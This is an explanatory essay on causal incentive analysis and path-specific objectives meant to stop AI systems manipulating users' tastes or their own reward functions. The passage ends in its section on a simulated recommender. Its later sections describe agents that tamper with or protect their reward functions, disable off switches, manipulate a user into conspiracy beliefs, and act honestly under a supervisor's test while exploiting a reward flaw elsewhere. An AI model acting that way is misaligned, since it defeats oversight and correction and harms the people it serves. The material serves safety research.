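# How blocked paths of influence reopen over time and through other agents

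## Cutting a path of influence at a single decision

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system, called an agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour actions that earn more. Sometimes an agent can increase its reward in ways nobody wanted. For example, an agent rewarded for clicks on the articles it recommends can earn more by finding articles its readers like, but also by changing the readers' tastes, since people with narrow, strong tastes are easier to predict. The obvious remedy is to penalise the agent for changing tastes, but someone would have to specify which changes are bad, and how bad.

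Several proposals avoid this question by changing how designers score each action, so that anything the agent gains by influencing the reader's tastes no longer counts. An agent that maximises the new score has nothing to gain from that influence. In causal terms, the designers score actions using a model without the path from the action, through the reader's tastes, to the reward. This has been proven to work for a single decision in isolation. But most agents make repeated decisions in a world where earlier decisions have lasting effects and other agents also act, and the influence can return under those conditions.

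### Diagrams and the test for a control incentive

The proof represents the situation with a causal influence diagram, as used in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). This is a graph whose arrows stand for direct causal influence and never form a loop. Some nodes are decisions, which the agent makes. Others are utilities, the rewards whose total the agent maximises, and no arrow leaves these. The rest are ordinary variables. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. Every node except the decisions has a function that fixes its value from its parents' values and some random noise. The agent supplies the function for its decisions, called its policy, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected total utility. Decision analysts had long used such diagrams to help people choose better, and *Agent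 Incentives* uses them to predict what a system will tend to do once trained on a given objective.

In their diagram of a recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. A second path runs from posts to clicks through the user's influenced opinions. The user's original opinions also affect the influenced ones, but no arrow runs from the decision to the original opinions.

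An agent has a control incentive (in full, an "instrumental control incentive") over a variable if it could gain reward by setting that variable through its action. This requires that the variable affect the agent's reward and that the agent's action affect the variable. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to run his sprinkler. He has a control incentive over his grass but not over the weather. He would like to control the weather, because it affects his grass, but the sprinkler can't change it.

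The formal definition of a control incentive uses two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable X, and the other acts through every other channel. There is a control incentive over X if changing the first copy alone changes the expected utility. Let X(d) be the value X takes after decision d, and let U(d, x) be the utility when the agent decides d and X has the value x. Then there is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal decision d*, some alternative d makes the expected value of U(d*, X(d)) differ from that of U(d*, X(d*)), given what the agent knows when it decides.

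A diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive over X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so the first copy of the decision makes no difference. If there is such a path, the incentive arises when every node on it copies the node before and all other nodes are zero. The utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1, and resetting X to the value it would have had under a choice of 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

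A missing path is therefore more informative than a present one. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, stresses that the test shows only that a diagram admits an incentive. A particular policy may not have that incentive or exploit it. The test also doesn't measure the incentive's strength, and its results depend on the diagram being accurate. In the recommender example, the test flags clicks and influenced opinions but not the original opinions.

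Control incentives do not cover side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would not light the fire if the insurers were going to pay anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to burn anyway. He therefore intends the payment but not the loss of the car, though he knows the car will burn. The paper defines intention by the reasons for the policy an agent actually chose, so it differs slightly from a control incentive, but the paper proves that the two have the same graphical test. Bob's diagram has an arrow from the fire to the car but none from the car to his utility.

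The recommender has a control incentive over opinions only if posts influence opinions and the influenced opinions affect the reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, observe that designers can do little about the first link. The second depends on the objective, which designers choose. They could reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system would still have reason to pick interesting posts, since predicted clicks depend on the posts, but changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. The predictor must not have learned the effects of opinion change from its training data, which designers might ensure by showing each person in the data only one post. A subtler worry is that an incentive to control a proxy, a variable that moves closely with opinion, can produce the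 same behaviour as an incentive to control opinion.

### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the world into a robust state, which the agent may change in pursuit of reward, and a delicate state, which it should not use as a means to reward. A part of the world is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that a good reward for it is hard to specify, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it easily does harm.

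They give several reasons why a state might be subtle. Its values may have no defensible ranking, as with a person's political views, or they may have one that nobody trusts the designers to write down. The state may be the machinery that computes the reward, in which case a tampered version might no longer penalize the tampering. The law may forbid the reward, as when the state is the market price of an asset. Or the designers may want a division of labour, just as people may ask judges to apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

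Removing the incentive to influence such a state makes things safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens at once when pressed on the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or uses it as a mallet. They also draw on a distinction from computing. Requiring a user to type out a whole phrase before deleting a project guards against accidents but not intruders, whereas a password guards against both. Their method suits things that are safe against accidents but open to intruders. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that political beliefs may be of this sort, since most people manage to think for themselves under influences from many directions. They call stability an empirical matter and a matter of degree. A single example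 can show that a state is unstable, but nobody has a way to prove that one is stable.

### The path-specific objective

The method is based on the path-specific effect, an idea from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. A path-specific effect is the difference an action makes when its influence spreads only along chosen paths, while the other paths behave as if the agent had taken some default action. An agent with a path-specific objective maximises an effect that excludes the paths through the delicate state.

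Let Z(a) be the value that the delicate state takes after action a, and let R(a, z) be the total reward when the agent takes action a and the delicate state has value z. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximizes the expected value of R(a, Z(a)). The path-specific objective instead maximizes the expected value of R(a, Z(ā)), where ā is the default action. The first argument is still the agent's actual action, so whatever it achieves through the robust state counts in full, but Z(ā) does not depend on a. (If more decisions follow, the calculation also needs an imputed policy, a rule those decisions are assumed to follow.) On the graph, replacing Z(a) with Z(ā) amounts to deleting every arrow into the delicate state from the action or the robust state. No path then leads from the action to the delicate state, so by the graphical test, an agent optimal for this objective has no control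 incentive over that state.

The values assumed for the delicate state are the baseline, and Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose them:

- With a policy baseline, designers pick a default policy that they trust and simulate how the delicate state would develop under it.
- With a state baseline, they assume a rule for how the delicate state changes by itself from one step to the next.
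- With a fixed state, they hold it at a recorded value, such as its value at the start.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulator of the whole system. A fixed state requires only a record and some reason to expect that little would have changed. The baseline must never depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly, because that would restore the deleted path.

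Some older safety proposals are special cases of path-specific objectives. For example, rewarding a recommender according to a frozen model of its user's preferences is a path-specific objective with a fixed state. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, identifies the same device in a proposal for agents that people can switch off. Such an agent prepares for a mixture of worlds with and without a shutdown instruction, and its objective ignores any effect its actions have on which one occurs.

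The drawback is that the objective depends on a quantity nobody can observe, namely the clicks of a reader who has seen article a but has the tastes of a reader who has seen ā. When effects take more than one time step, experiments alone cannot determine such quantities, though a simulator can. For real users, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points to work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who infer a user's hidden preferences from gradual shifts in behaviour over long records of interaction. This method also relies on assumptions about how preferences change.

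### A recommender with two articles

Suppose a recommender makes one decision, whether to show a reader a plain article or one that narrows the reader's taste. The plain article earns 5 now and leaves the reader's taste broad, and a reader with broad taste brings in 5 later. The narrowing article is a little less appealing and earns 4 now, but a reader with narrow taste is easy to please and brings in 10 later. The default action is to show the plain article.

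| Article | Now | Later, with taste as it really develops | Ordinary score | Later, with taste held at its default | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Narrowing | 4 | 10 | 14 | 5 | 9 |

Ordinary scoring favours the narrowing article by 14 to 10, entirely because of its effect on the reader's taste. Resetting that taste to broad while keeping the narrowing article lowers the total from 14 to 9. This kind of fall meets the definition of a control incentive. The article's lead of 4 combines a loss of 1 on the direct path with a gain of 5 through taste. The path-specific objective counts only the loss, so the plain article wins by 10 to 9 and the incentive to narrow the reader's taste is gone.

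The choice of default doesn't affect the ranking here. If the default were the narrowing article, the score would be calculated with a narrow taste in both rows, and the plain article would still win, 15 to 14. The default would affect the ranking if the articles' own earnings depended on taste, for example if readers with narrow taste were more likely to click on the narrowing article.

The cut changes only the scoring model, and the path still exists in the world. The 9 in the last column therefore does not predict what the narrowing article would earn. If the recommender showed that article anyway, for example through a random exploratory action, the reader's taste would still narrow and the 10 would arrive later.

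### Returning effects and returning incentives

A third article, a very good one on a single topic, earns 6 now on its merits and narrows the reader's taste as much as the narrowing article does. Its path-specific score is 6 plus 5, or 11, which beats the plain article's 10. The recommender shows it, the reader's taste narrows, and the later reward comes to 10, for a real total of 16. The recommender benefits from the changed taste, although that benefit played no part in its choice. We can call this a returning effect, meaning that the delicate state changes anyway and the agent later benefits, without having earned any reward for causing the change.

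Farquhar and colleagues built a small test world in which this happens. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 by taking the long way and 10 by taking the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can shove that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective, whose score assumes that the person stays on the path, goes the long way and earns 1. The researchers then gave the second agent a one in ten chance of acting randomly at each step. It now sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short way, which raises its average reward to 1.43. They regard this as mostly desirable, since the agent adapts to the actual state of the world but still does not push anyone in order to get through.

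The second experiment uses an existing simulation of a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. It treats users' loyalty, which grows when they click, as robust state, and their interests, which shift toward whatever they see, as delicate state. Path-specific scoring reduced the drift in users' preferences by the end of training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. The three baselines did about equally well, with the policy baseline marginally best. But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, and accurate recommendations cause more because they show people the same topics more often. Preferences in this simulation are not stable, so removing the incentive to change them slows the harm but does not prevent it.

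Disagreement about how much a returning effect matters is partly disagreement about what counts as an incentive. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, sum up the path-specific approach as "Don't try to change", in contrast to methods that penalise change from any cause. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds the narrower reading too permissive. An agent rewarded only for randomness in its own behaviour may influence people a great deal, yet it has no control incentive over them, so the paper adopts a broader, more conservative notion that includes such cases. Carey's thesis gives the two ideas separate names, using "impact incentive" for a tendency to influence something either as a means or as a side effect. Separate names seem better because the remedies differ. If an objective already ignores gains through taste,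 removing the incentive to change taste will not stop the third article, and anyone who wants to stop it has to measure or limit the change itself.

The claim that an incentive is absent also assumes an optimal agent, and trained systems may not be optimal. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the same graphical test to language-model agents and warn that removing an incentive from training does not guarantee that the behaviour is absent, since a model may have learned it elsewhere.

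An incentive returns when the agent, or the process that selects it, again earns reward for causing the change. Suppose a company runs two recommenders, one that shows the plain article and one that shows the narrowing article, and after a month keeps whichever has actually collected more points. It keeps the second, by 14 to 10. The company may believe that it uses a path-specific objective, and its scoring model does use one, but choosing between the systems by their actual totals brings back the 5 points that the model leaves out.

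One way to tell the two apart is to suppose that a reader with narrow taste later brings in only 5, the same as anyone else. The recommender with three articles makes the same choices as before, because the extra 5 never entered its score. The company switches to the plain recommender, which now leads by 10 to 9. When behaviour depends on the value of the change, as the company's does, stability gives little protection. A stable state withstands actions that are not aimed at it, but a company that keeps its top earner month after month is searching, knowingly or not, for actions that can change that state.

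## How a cut path returns through the agent's own later decisions

Unlike the recommender with two articles, a working recommender makes many choices, and each one changes what it can do later. Some actions don't change a reader's tastes immediately but give the recommender a new way to change them next week. Deleting the arrow from such an action to the reader's tastes doesn't prevent this influence, because it runs through next week's decision.

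### The graph for repeated decisions

Farquhar and colleagues model repeated decisions as a Markov decision process, in which each new state depends only on the previous state and the agent's action in it. At each step t, the state has a robust part Sₜ and a delicate part Zₜ. The agent sees both parts and its latest reward, then chooses an action Aₜ. The action and both parts of the state can affect both parts of the next state, and through them later rewards.

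The first action, A₀, can reach the delicate state Z₂ along several paths, including these:

- A₀ → Z₁ → Z₂. The action changes the reader's tastes at once, and the change lasts.
- A₀ → S₁ → Z₂. The action changes something else, which then changes the reader's tastes without further help from the agent.
- A₀ → S₁ → A₁ → Z₂. The action changes something else, which leads the agent to choose a different second action, and that action changes the reader's tastes.

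Removing the arrow A₀ → Z₁ blocks only the first path in the list. Farquhar and colleagues therefore remove the arrows into the delicate state from actions and from the robust state, both at the present step and at every later one. They keep the arrows from each Zₜ to the next, so the reader's tastes can still develop on their own in the model.

The graphical test for a control incentive applies to diagrams with one decision, and this graph has many. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues mention the usual workaround, which is to assume a rule, called an imputed policy, for the later decisions. Those decisions then become ordinary variables that respond to what the agent sees, leaving only the present decision open. Farquhar and colleagues impute the policy that the agent currently expects its future self to follow. This makes the test applicable but does not protect the reader's tastes.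 The later action A₁ is now an ordinary node on the path from A₀ to those tastes, and a control incentive is still possible if that path remains in the model.

### A recommender that builds a mailing tool

Suppose a recommender makes three decisions about a reader whose taste starts out broad. Plain content earns 5 at any step. The recommender can instead use the first step to build a mailing tool, which earns 4 and doesn't affect the reader's taste. If the tool exists, the recommender can use the second step to send a campaign, which earns 4 and narrows the reader's taste. In the third step, it can show hooked content, which is made for people who want a single topic. Hooked content earns 10 if the reader's taste is narrow but only 2 if it is broad.

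Plain content throughout earns 15, and the tool, the campaign and the hooked content together earn 18. Suppose the imputed policy sends the campaign whenever the tool exists, and then shows whichever content suits the reader's taste. The scores depend on which paths the designers cut:

| Decision | Paths to taste that designers cut | Score for building or sending | Score for plain content |
|---|---|---|---|
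| First: build the tool? | None | 4 + 4 + 10 = 18 | 15 |
| First: build the tool? | Only the direct arrow | 4 + 4 + 10 = 18 | 15 |
| First: build the tool? | All, including those through the second decision | 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 | 15 |
| Second, if the tool exists: send the campaign? | None | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 |
| Second, if the tool exists: send the campaign? | All | 4 + 5 = 9 | 10 |

Cutting the direct arrow makes no difference, because building the tool never affected taste directly, but cutting every path does make a difference. In the score of 13, the campaign still goes out and earns its 4, but the reader's taste develops as if the recommender had shown plain content. The reader therefore has broad taste at the third step and brings in 5.

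Cutting the paths for the first decision doesn't protect the second. Suppose the tool also saves the company some work, so that building it earns 7 instead of 4. With every path cut, building it scores 7 + 4 + 5, or 16, and the recommender builds it for a good reason. If the paths aren't cut for the second decision, the recommender then sends the campaign, which scores 14 against 10 for the alternative. Designers have to cut the paths again for each decision the agent makes.

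In the original example, protecting only the second decision would be enough. A recommender that expects its protected later decision to leave the tool unused scores the tool at 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 and shows plain content instead. This works only because the campaign requires a decision. If the tool sent campaigns automatically, there would be no later decision to protect, and the designers would have to cut the arrow from the robust state to taste. Neither approach prevents returning effects, in which a later decision exploits a change that has already happened.

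A blunter fix is to leave later rewards out of the score. Farquhar and colleagues prove in *MONA* that an ordinary reinforcement learner can have a control incentive over every later state and reward, whereas an agent under their myopic training has none beyond the present step. A myopic recommender would compare 4 with 5 and never build the tool. This training needs no imputed policy, but the recommender will also pass over harmless tools whose benefits come later, unless someone rewards foresight immediately.

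### The agent's own habits as part of the baseline

The baseline has a less obvious gap. Farquhar and colleagues' formal definition uses a default action for the present step and an imputed policy for the later ones. Read literally, this sets the delicate state to the values it would have if the agent took the default action now and then carried on as expected. The changes the agent will later make to the reader's tastes then count as part of those tastes' natural course.

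Suppose that the mailing tool exists from the start and that a better campaign earns 6 on its own merits while still narrowing the reader's taste. At the second decision, with every path cut, the agent sends this campaign because it earns 6 + 5, compared with 5 + 5 for the alternative. The agent gets no credit for narrowing the reader's taste, but the taste narrows anyway. The first decision is now between plain content, which earns 5, and commissioning a new series of hooked content. The series earns 3 now and raises the third step's earnings from 10 to 14, but only if the reader's taste is narrow.

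If the baseline uses a default action now and the expected policy afterwards, it includes the campaign, so the reader has narrow taste by the third step. Commissioning the series then scores 23 (3 + 6 + 14), and plain content scores 21 (5 + 6 + 10). If the designers instead calculate the baseline with plain content at all three steps, the reader's taste stays broad. The series then scores only 14 (3 + 6 + 5), and plain content scores 16.

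Neither score rewards the first decision for narrowing the reader's taste, because neither baseline depends on the first action. The graphical test also shows no control incentive. But when the default is imposed for only one step, the recommender spends money now to profit from its own later influence on the reader. The more its later policy affects readers, the more profitable such investments appear to be.

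The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues avoids this because it runs a trusted default policy at every later step. It also helps with training. They note that the usual proofs that a learning algorithm converges require a baseline that does not depend on the policy the agent is learning. A baseline built from the agent's own expected behaviour fails this requirement.

The repair makes the recommender earn less. In the example, the campaign does go out and the reader's taste does narrow, so the series would have earned 2 more in total than plain content. The policy baseline makes the recommender plan for a reader with broad taste, but the reader's taste will have narrowed by the third step.

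Some methods deliberately use the agent's own policy as the baseline. In decoupled approval, a method by Uesato and colleagues (2020) for preventing reward tampering, the agent takes one action but receives feedback about another. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's current one, sampled separately. This breaks the link between an action and its own feedback, but it gives no independent standard for what the delicate state would look like without the agent.

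### Why experiments cannot supply the score

Experiments on real users generally cannot determine a path-specific score when effects take more than one step. The reason is a theorem about graphs.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates the problem with AZT, a drug for AIDS patients. In its simplified model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it. They need the patient to have the pneumonia that AZT causes, because pneumonia affects survival directly. But they also need the same patient not to have it, so that doctors give the same antibiotics they would have given without AZT, and no experiment can put one patient in both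 conditions.

Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it must carry one value of the treatment along one path and a different value along another. A variable is a recanting witness if an unblocked path leads to it from the cause, and both an unblocked path and a blocked path lead from it to the outcome. Experiments cannot determine the path-specific effect if such a variable exists, but they can if there is none and no hidden factor influences two variables at once. AZT also causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers. The headaches don't affect survival directly, so researchers can isolate AZT's effect through painkillers, but not its effect through antibiotics.

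In the graph for repeated decisions, Farquhar and colleagues identify S₁, the robust state after the first action, as a recanting witness. The score must use the actual first action when it counts S₁'s effect on reward through later robust states, but the default action when it counts S₁'s effect through the reader's tastes. The second action in the mailing example has the same double role, because the score must treat the campaign as sent when counting the 4 it earns and as not sent when counting its effect on taste. (Farquhar and colleagues misplace a negation when they state the general condition for a recanting witness, but they apply the condition correctly.)

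Under the theorem, experiments can determine the score if designers remove only the direct arrow from the first action to taste, because every blocked path then begins at the action itself and there is no recanting witness. But that cut left the mailing tool ahead by 18 to 15. The cut that works removes arrows further along, which makes the score impossible to determine by experiment.

The proof uses two models that no experiment can distinguish. For a recommender example, suppose two thirds of readers join a mailing list when they see a plain page and one third join when they see a new page. In one world, two thirds would join only from the plain page and the other third only from the new one, so every reader's decision depends on the page. In another world, a third would join from either page, a third only from the plain page, and a third from neither. Showing pages to readers at random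 produces the same figures in both worlds.

Suppose that membership gives a reader narrow taste, and that readers who are members or have narrow taste always click later, while others click half the time. The path-specific score for the new page combines the membership a reader would have after the new page with the taste they would have after the plain one, so only readers who would join from neither page can fail to click. There are no such readers in the world where everyone responds to the change, so the score is 1. In the other world, a third of readers would join from neither page and half of them don't click, so the score is 5/6.

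### What a simulator has to assume

Unlike an experiment, a simulator can run the same reader twice with the same random numbers, once for each page, and combine the results. But designers could write a simulator of either world above, and each would match all the data. The combined result therefore depends on an assumption about how one person's responses to different actions are related. That assumption is true by construction if the training environment is itself only a simulation, but if the simulator stands in for real readers, no test on those readers can confirm it.

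One of several such assumptions researchers have proposed is that a reader's responses to the two pages are independent, which makes the score in the example 8/9. Medical statisticians rely on a related assumption to separate a treatment's direct effects from its indirect ones. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe it as hard to test and to justify from background knowledge, and give a practical case in which it fails. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, study how an action's effects travel through other agents' later decisions, and assume noise monotonicity. For a variable with only two values, this implies that a change of action never pushes two people in opposite directions. The assumption would rule out the world in which every reader responds to the change,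 which would make the score 5/6.

Avin and colleagues point out that the problem does not arise in linear models. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops four ways to recover a path-specific effect despite a recanting witness, using measured stand-ins for hidden factors and some further assumptions. These methods help where the extra assumptions are credible, which designers would have to argue case by case.

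The cautious alternative is to calculate every score that the data allow. In the example, this gives a range from 5/6 to 1, which may be narrow enough to choose between two pages. But *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that assumption-free bounds are often very wide or even run from 0 to 1, and that loose bounds quickly compound from step to step. Most work on Markov decision processes instead assumes one particular causal model. A follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), derives bounds for when the transition probabilities are also uncertain.

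A wrong estimate does not bring back the incentive, however. Farquhar and colleagues observe that all their ways of estimating the baseline produce a scoring model with no path from the present action to the delicate state. If the simulator predicts the wrong taste, the recommender may choose worse articles, but it still can't raise its score by changing the reader's taste.

### Scoring the future by the present reward function

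Later decisions cause a different problem when the delicate state is the agent's own reward function. Users may want to correct this function while the agent is running, and the agent may be able to interfere with it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the agent judges all future states by its current reward function. If Θₜ is the reward function in force at step t, an ordinary agent at step k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps, while the modified agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). Changing a later reward function no longer changes how the modified agent scores a given future, so it has no direct reason to tamper.

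But the later reward function still guides the agent's later actions. If a user changes the function tomorrow, the agent will then pursue something else, which is a loss by today's standard. The path runs from the present action to the later reward function, then to the later action, the later state, and finally the reward as measured by today's function. An agent that takes this path into account again has a control incentive over the later function, in this case to keep it unchanged. The paper connects this with Steve Omohundro's well-known argument that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals. Such foresight can also lead an agent to limit what its later self can do, for example to lower a penalty.

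An agent that ignores the change has no such incentive, because it chooses each action as if its present reward function would also guide all its later actions. The other agent assumes that its later actions will follow whatever reward function is then in force. In the terms used for the recommender, the two agents differ in their imputed policy. The full cut of Farquhar and colleagues has the same effect as ignoring the change, because later decisions in their scoring model respond to the baseline value of the delicate state.

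The paper illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the reward function, and stepping on certain tiles switches the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An optimal ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that uses its current reward function and foresees its later behaviour avoids both the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up gathering diamonds, as the user intended.

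An agent that ignores the change acts inconsistently. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, spend several more pushing them out to make room for diamonds. It never prepares for a correction, even one it could easily predict, and it has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

The absence of an incentive also requires that the reward function affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. If other people can inspect the reward function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For the agent that foresees its later behaviour to aim only at preserving the function, the function must also reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter it to learn from the user's reaction.

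Opinion on which agent is safer has shifted. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) favoured agents with foresight. Its example is a chess program that discovers a command for setting its own utility to the maximum for every outcome. A program that foresees the result and judges it by its present goal will not use the command, because its later self would stop trying to win. A program without foresight is indifferent to the command and may ruin itself by accident. But the paper conceded that a program with foresight would resist its designers' corrections and might switch off its own learning or exploration. In the 2019 paper, the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

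### Which learning algorithms look ahead

Designers may make this choice without noticing, because common learning algorithms differ in how they treat later decisions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared what four algorithms learn on two small tasks where something sometimes replaces the action the agent chose. In one task, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent passes a bottle of whisky, and drinking it gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random.

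| Algorithm | What it assumes about the next action | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action its policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that actually takes place | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing; it compares total rewards | Yes | No |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value each action as if nothing will interfere with later ones. Agents trained with them therefore have no incentive to prevent an interruption or stay sober. The other two algorithms learn from what happens next, including any interference, so their agents avoid both interruption and drunkenness. Langlois and Everitt proved corresponding results for simple versions of Q-learning and the two forms of Sarsa. An agent could behave well on both tasks only if its designers treated drunkenness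 as a fact about the world and interruption as a change to the agent's action.

In a third task, the agent chooses between a real job and a simulated one, and can do either honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. If it chooses the real job, a supervisor first tests its policy in the simulation and aborts the job if the policy exploits the flaw there. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real job, tried to exploit the flaw and were caught every time. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the intervention by choosing the simulated job, where it could exploit the flaw unsupervised. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the real job. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the algorithms with the lowest rewards may be preferable here, since their failures make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

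An agent can also be designed to plan for corrections without resisting them. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that uses the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy from the start. In the grid, an agent following the safe policy walks to the user and stays there, so the actual agent predicts that it would have been rewarded for diamonds and gathers them. Its actions cannot change this hypothetical function, and it can prepare for what the user is likely to want. It may still have an incentive to find out what the function would have been, possibly by pressing the user for answers. Because the method imposes the safe policy at every step of the hypothetical history, it also needs a reliable prediction of how the user would have behaved in that history.

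## How changes left in the world carry influence forward

If designers cut every path into a reader's tastes at every decision the recommender makes, the recommender gains nothing by changing those tastes. It can still gain from tastes that have already changed, because each decision starts from the current state of the world, including any effects of earlier decisions.

### What the cut leaves in place

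The cut protects only later values of the delicate state. The current value Zₜ is already fixed when the agent chooses. The agent observes Zₜ, which still has arrows to the rewards. Designers want those arrows because a recommender that ignored its reader's present tastes would be useless. But the agent's calculation is the same whether the reader's taste was always narrow or the recommender narrowed it last week.

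Carey and colleagues call this sensitivity a response incentive. An agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy would, in some circumstances, decide differently if the variable changed. Their example is a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, and that number affects attendance, so the best decision depends on it. The lecturer can't change the number, so has no control incentive on it. A diagram admits a response incentive on a variable if the variable affects something the agent observes, that observation is informative about the reward even given everything else the agent knows, and the decision can affect the reward. A path-specific objective removes the control incentive on future tastes but keeps the response incentive on present tastes.

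In the mailing example, suppose a glitch narrows the reader's taste in the first of ten weeks. From then on, hooked content scores 10 each week and plain content scores 5, so the recommender collects 90 over the remaining nine weeks instead of 45.

The cut also removes any incentive to repair the damage. Suppose one week of plain content would restore the reader's broad taste, after which the reader would bring in 12 points a week. An ordinary recommender would give up 5 points once to gain 2 a week afterwards if at least three weeks remained. The path-specific recommender keeps showing hooked content because its score for the later weeks is the same whatever it shows now.

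### The barging experiment

The ice-cream world of Farquhar and colleagues is the simplest demonstration. What each of the agent's three actions does depends on where the person is standing:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Earns 1; the run ends | Earns 1; the run ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Earns 10; the run ends |
| Shove the person | Person falls in the river; earns 0 | Nothing happens |

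The path-specific agent never shoves on purpose, but it has a 0.1 chance of acting at random at each step, and the resulting accidental shoves raised its mean reward from 1 to 1.43.

Farquhar and colleagues also scored the agents by a corrected reward that deducts 11 for a shove. Designers could write such a penalty for this toy world, but the method is meant for cases where they can't. By that measure the ordinary agent gets −1, the path-specific agent that never slips gets 1, and the one that slips gets 0.9. The slipping agent averages 1.43 without the penalty, so it must shove in about one run in twenty. Each of those runs gives an uncorrected reward of 10 instead of 1, which raises the average from 1 to 1.43.

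The corrected reward also explains why they count the agent's adaptability as a merit. If an agent still took the long way after an accident, the person would be just as wet, and the agent would incur the same penalty and also miss the ice cream. Its corrected score would be about 0.5.

The example is favorable to adaptability, however, because the run ends at the ice cream and walking along an empty path does the person no further harm. Adaptability becomes a fault when exploiting the changed state prolongs or deepens the change, as when a recommender shows more of the same topic to a reader whose interests have narrowed. It is also a fault when the agent could easily have undone the damage.

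Another danger arises when what the agent changes is the standard people judge it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. If he became a believer, he would value being left alone at −100 and being shown the theories at 100. Suppose the system maximises Bob's total satisfaction, scored at each step by the values he holds then. If it plans two steps ahead, it leaves him alone, because 10 + 10 is more than −100 + 100. If it plans three steps ahead, it turns him into a believer, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 10 + 10 + 10.

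The system gives up some reward once to make the conversion and gains reward at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for deterministic worlds in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return from the second to the first. If the average reward attainable after the change exceeds the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will bring the change about.

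Scoring by Bob's original preferences prevents this, so the system leaves him alone. But if Bob becomes a believer some other way and the designers then relearn his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracies and to convert him again if he recovers. Relearning his preferences periodically doesn't necessarily help, because Bob the believer may ask to stay as he is.

### Drift in the simulated recommender

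In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, each recommendation makes a user slightly more interested in what it shows. At each step, neural networks receive a sample of users, in which loyal users appear more often, and choose an article type for each user. The networks learn from the clicks, and every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful.

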